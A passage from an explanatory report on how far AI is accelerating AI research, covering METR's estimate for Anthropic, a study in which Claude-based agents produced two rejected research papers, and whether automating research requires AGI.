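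This estimate may be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also relies on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic removed most of the material METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check and promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

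METR's evidence is still better than surveys of employees. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. One person's gain on some tasks does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report and for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI had fully automated research.

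A twofold acceleration is compatible with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues. AI might double the speed of progress and then increase it no further, like a better tool that everyone has already adopted. A self-sustaining acceleration would require each gain in speed to cause another. The two findings also come from overlapping groups, because Cunningham and a coauthor work at METR.

It is unclear what a company should do if it crosses the threshold. Restricting the newest model may not slow research much, as OpenAI found in August when it tightened security on GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, the number of chips used for models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

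### Two rejected papers

Most tests of how well AI can do AI research give it a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the parts of research that have no such number. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. The agents could not find the answers online, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the questions well enough to judge the results.

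One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data too different from what it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of experiments, the writing and the conclusions. One agent had tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed.

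The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the surrounding software. Among the researchers' collaborators, 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small experiments. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again, and finished with more than half of their money unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

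Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Companies have since released stronger models, and Anthropic has reported results that seem to point the other way. Its staff compared AI's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Both results could be right, because choosing a good next step may be much easier than completing a whole project.

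The main uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than on improving one measurable thing after another. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much companies rely on each. If measurable improvements are enough, agents that cannot write a good paper could still speed up progress a great deal.

### Whether automated research requires AGI

Some of these thresholds do not require AGI under the more demanding definitions. METR estimates that Anthropic is close to a twofold acceleration, yet the best model on the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2, completes only 41.3% of the freelance projects, which falls short of "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's research intern needs people to choose and direct its tasks, and an automated coder would only have to program.

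Full automation is a harder case, but Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think that it could also happen without AGI. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are part of the feedback loop, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, which are not. AI can practise improving algorithms millions of times because a computer can quickly check whether a new program trains a model faster. Checking whether a business plan or a piece of legal advice was good takes longer. AI might therefore become far better than people at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at much else.

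Such a system would fail most of the definitions of AGI. It might be unable to tell whether two rhythms are the same, which would lower its score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Very few people are paid to do AI research, so a system that did all of it would still be far from doing most paid work. The system might also need far more experience than a person to learn anything outside AI research.

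The opposing argument is that AI research involves more than optimisation. A system that replaced everyone at an AI company would have to choose which questions to pursue, notice when a test no longer measured anything useful, and abandon a favourite idea that had failed. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did these things badly. If a machine needs general intelligence to do them well, then fully automated research requires AGI. The system would also have to teach its successors law, medicine and every other subject that customers pay for, which means recognising good work in all of them.

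By this argument, the system might even qualify as AGI by Chollet's standard. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a built-in skill to the engineer, and here the engineer would be the AI. But the AI would still have to acquire skills about as efficiently as people do, so a system that trained a huge new model for every unfamiliar task would not qualify.

Whether AI that automates AI research must be AGI depends largely on what the research is for. AI that only has to keep improving measurable abilities probably doesn't need to be AGI. AI that took over all the work of a company trying to build AGI would need most of the abilities that the cognitive definitions list, though perhaps not hearing. It could still fail OpenAI's definition if physical jobs count. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities in the near term, but add that a narrow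 system might discover a much more efficient way of learning and so become broader.

AGI could also exist without automating AI research. Most well-educated adults cannot do AI research, so a machine could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and still be no use to an AI company until it learned the subject.

Faster progress in narrow abilities could be dangerous well before anyone built AGI. A computer can check at once whether an attack on another computer works, so skill at cyberattacks might improve about as fast as skill at AI research. Skill at making biological weapons would probably improve more slowly, because finding out what works requires laboratory experiments.
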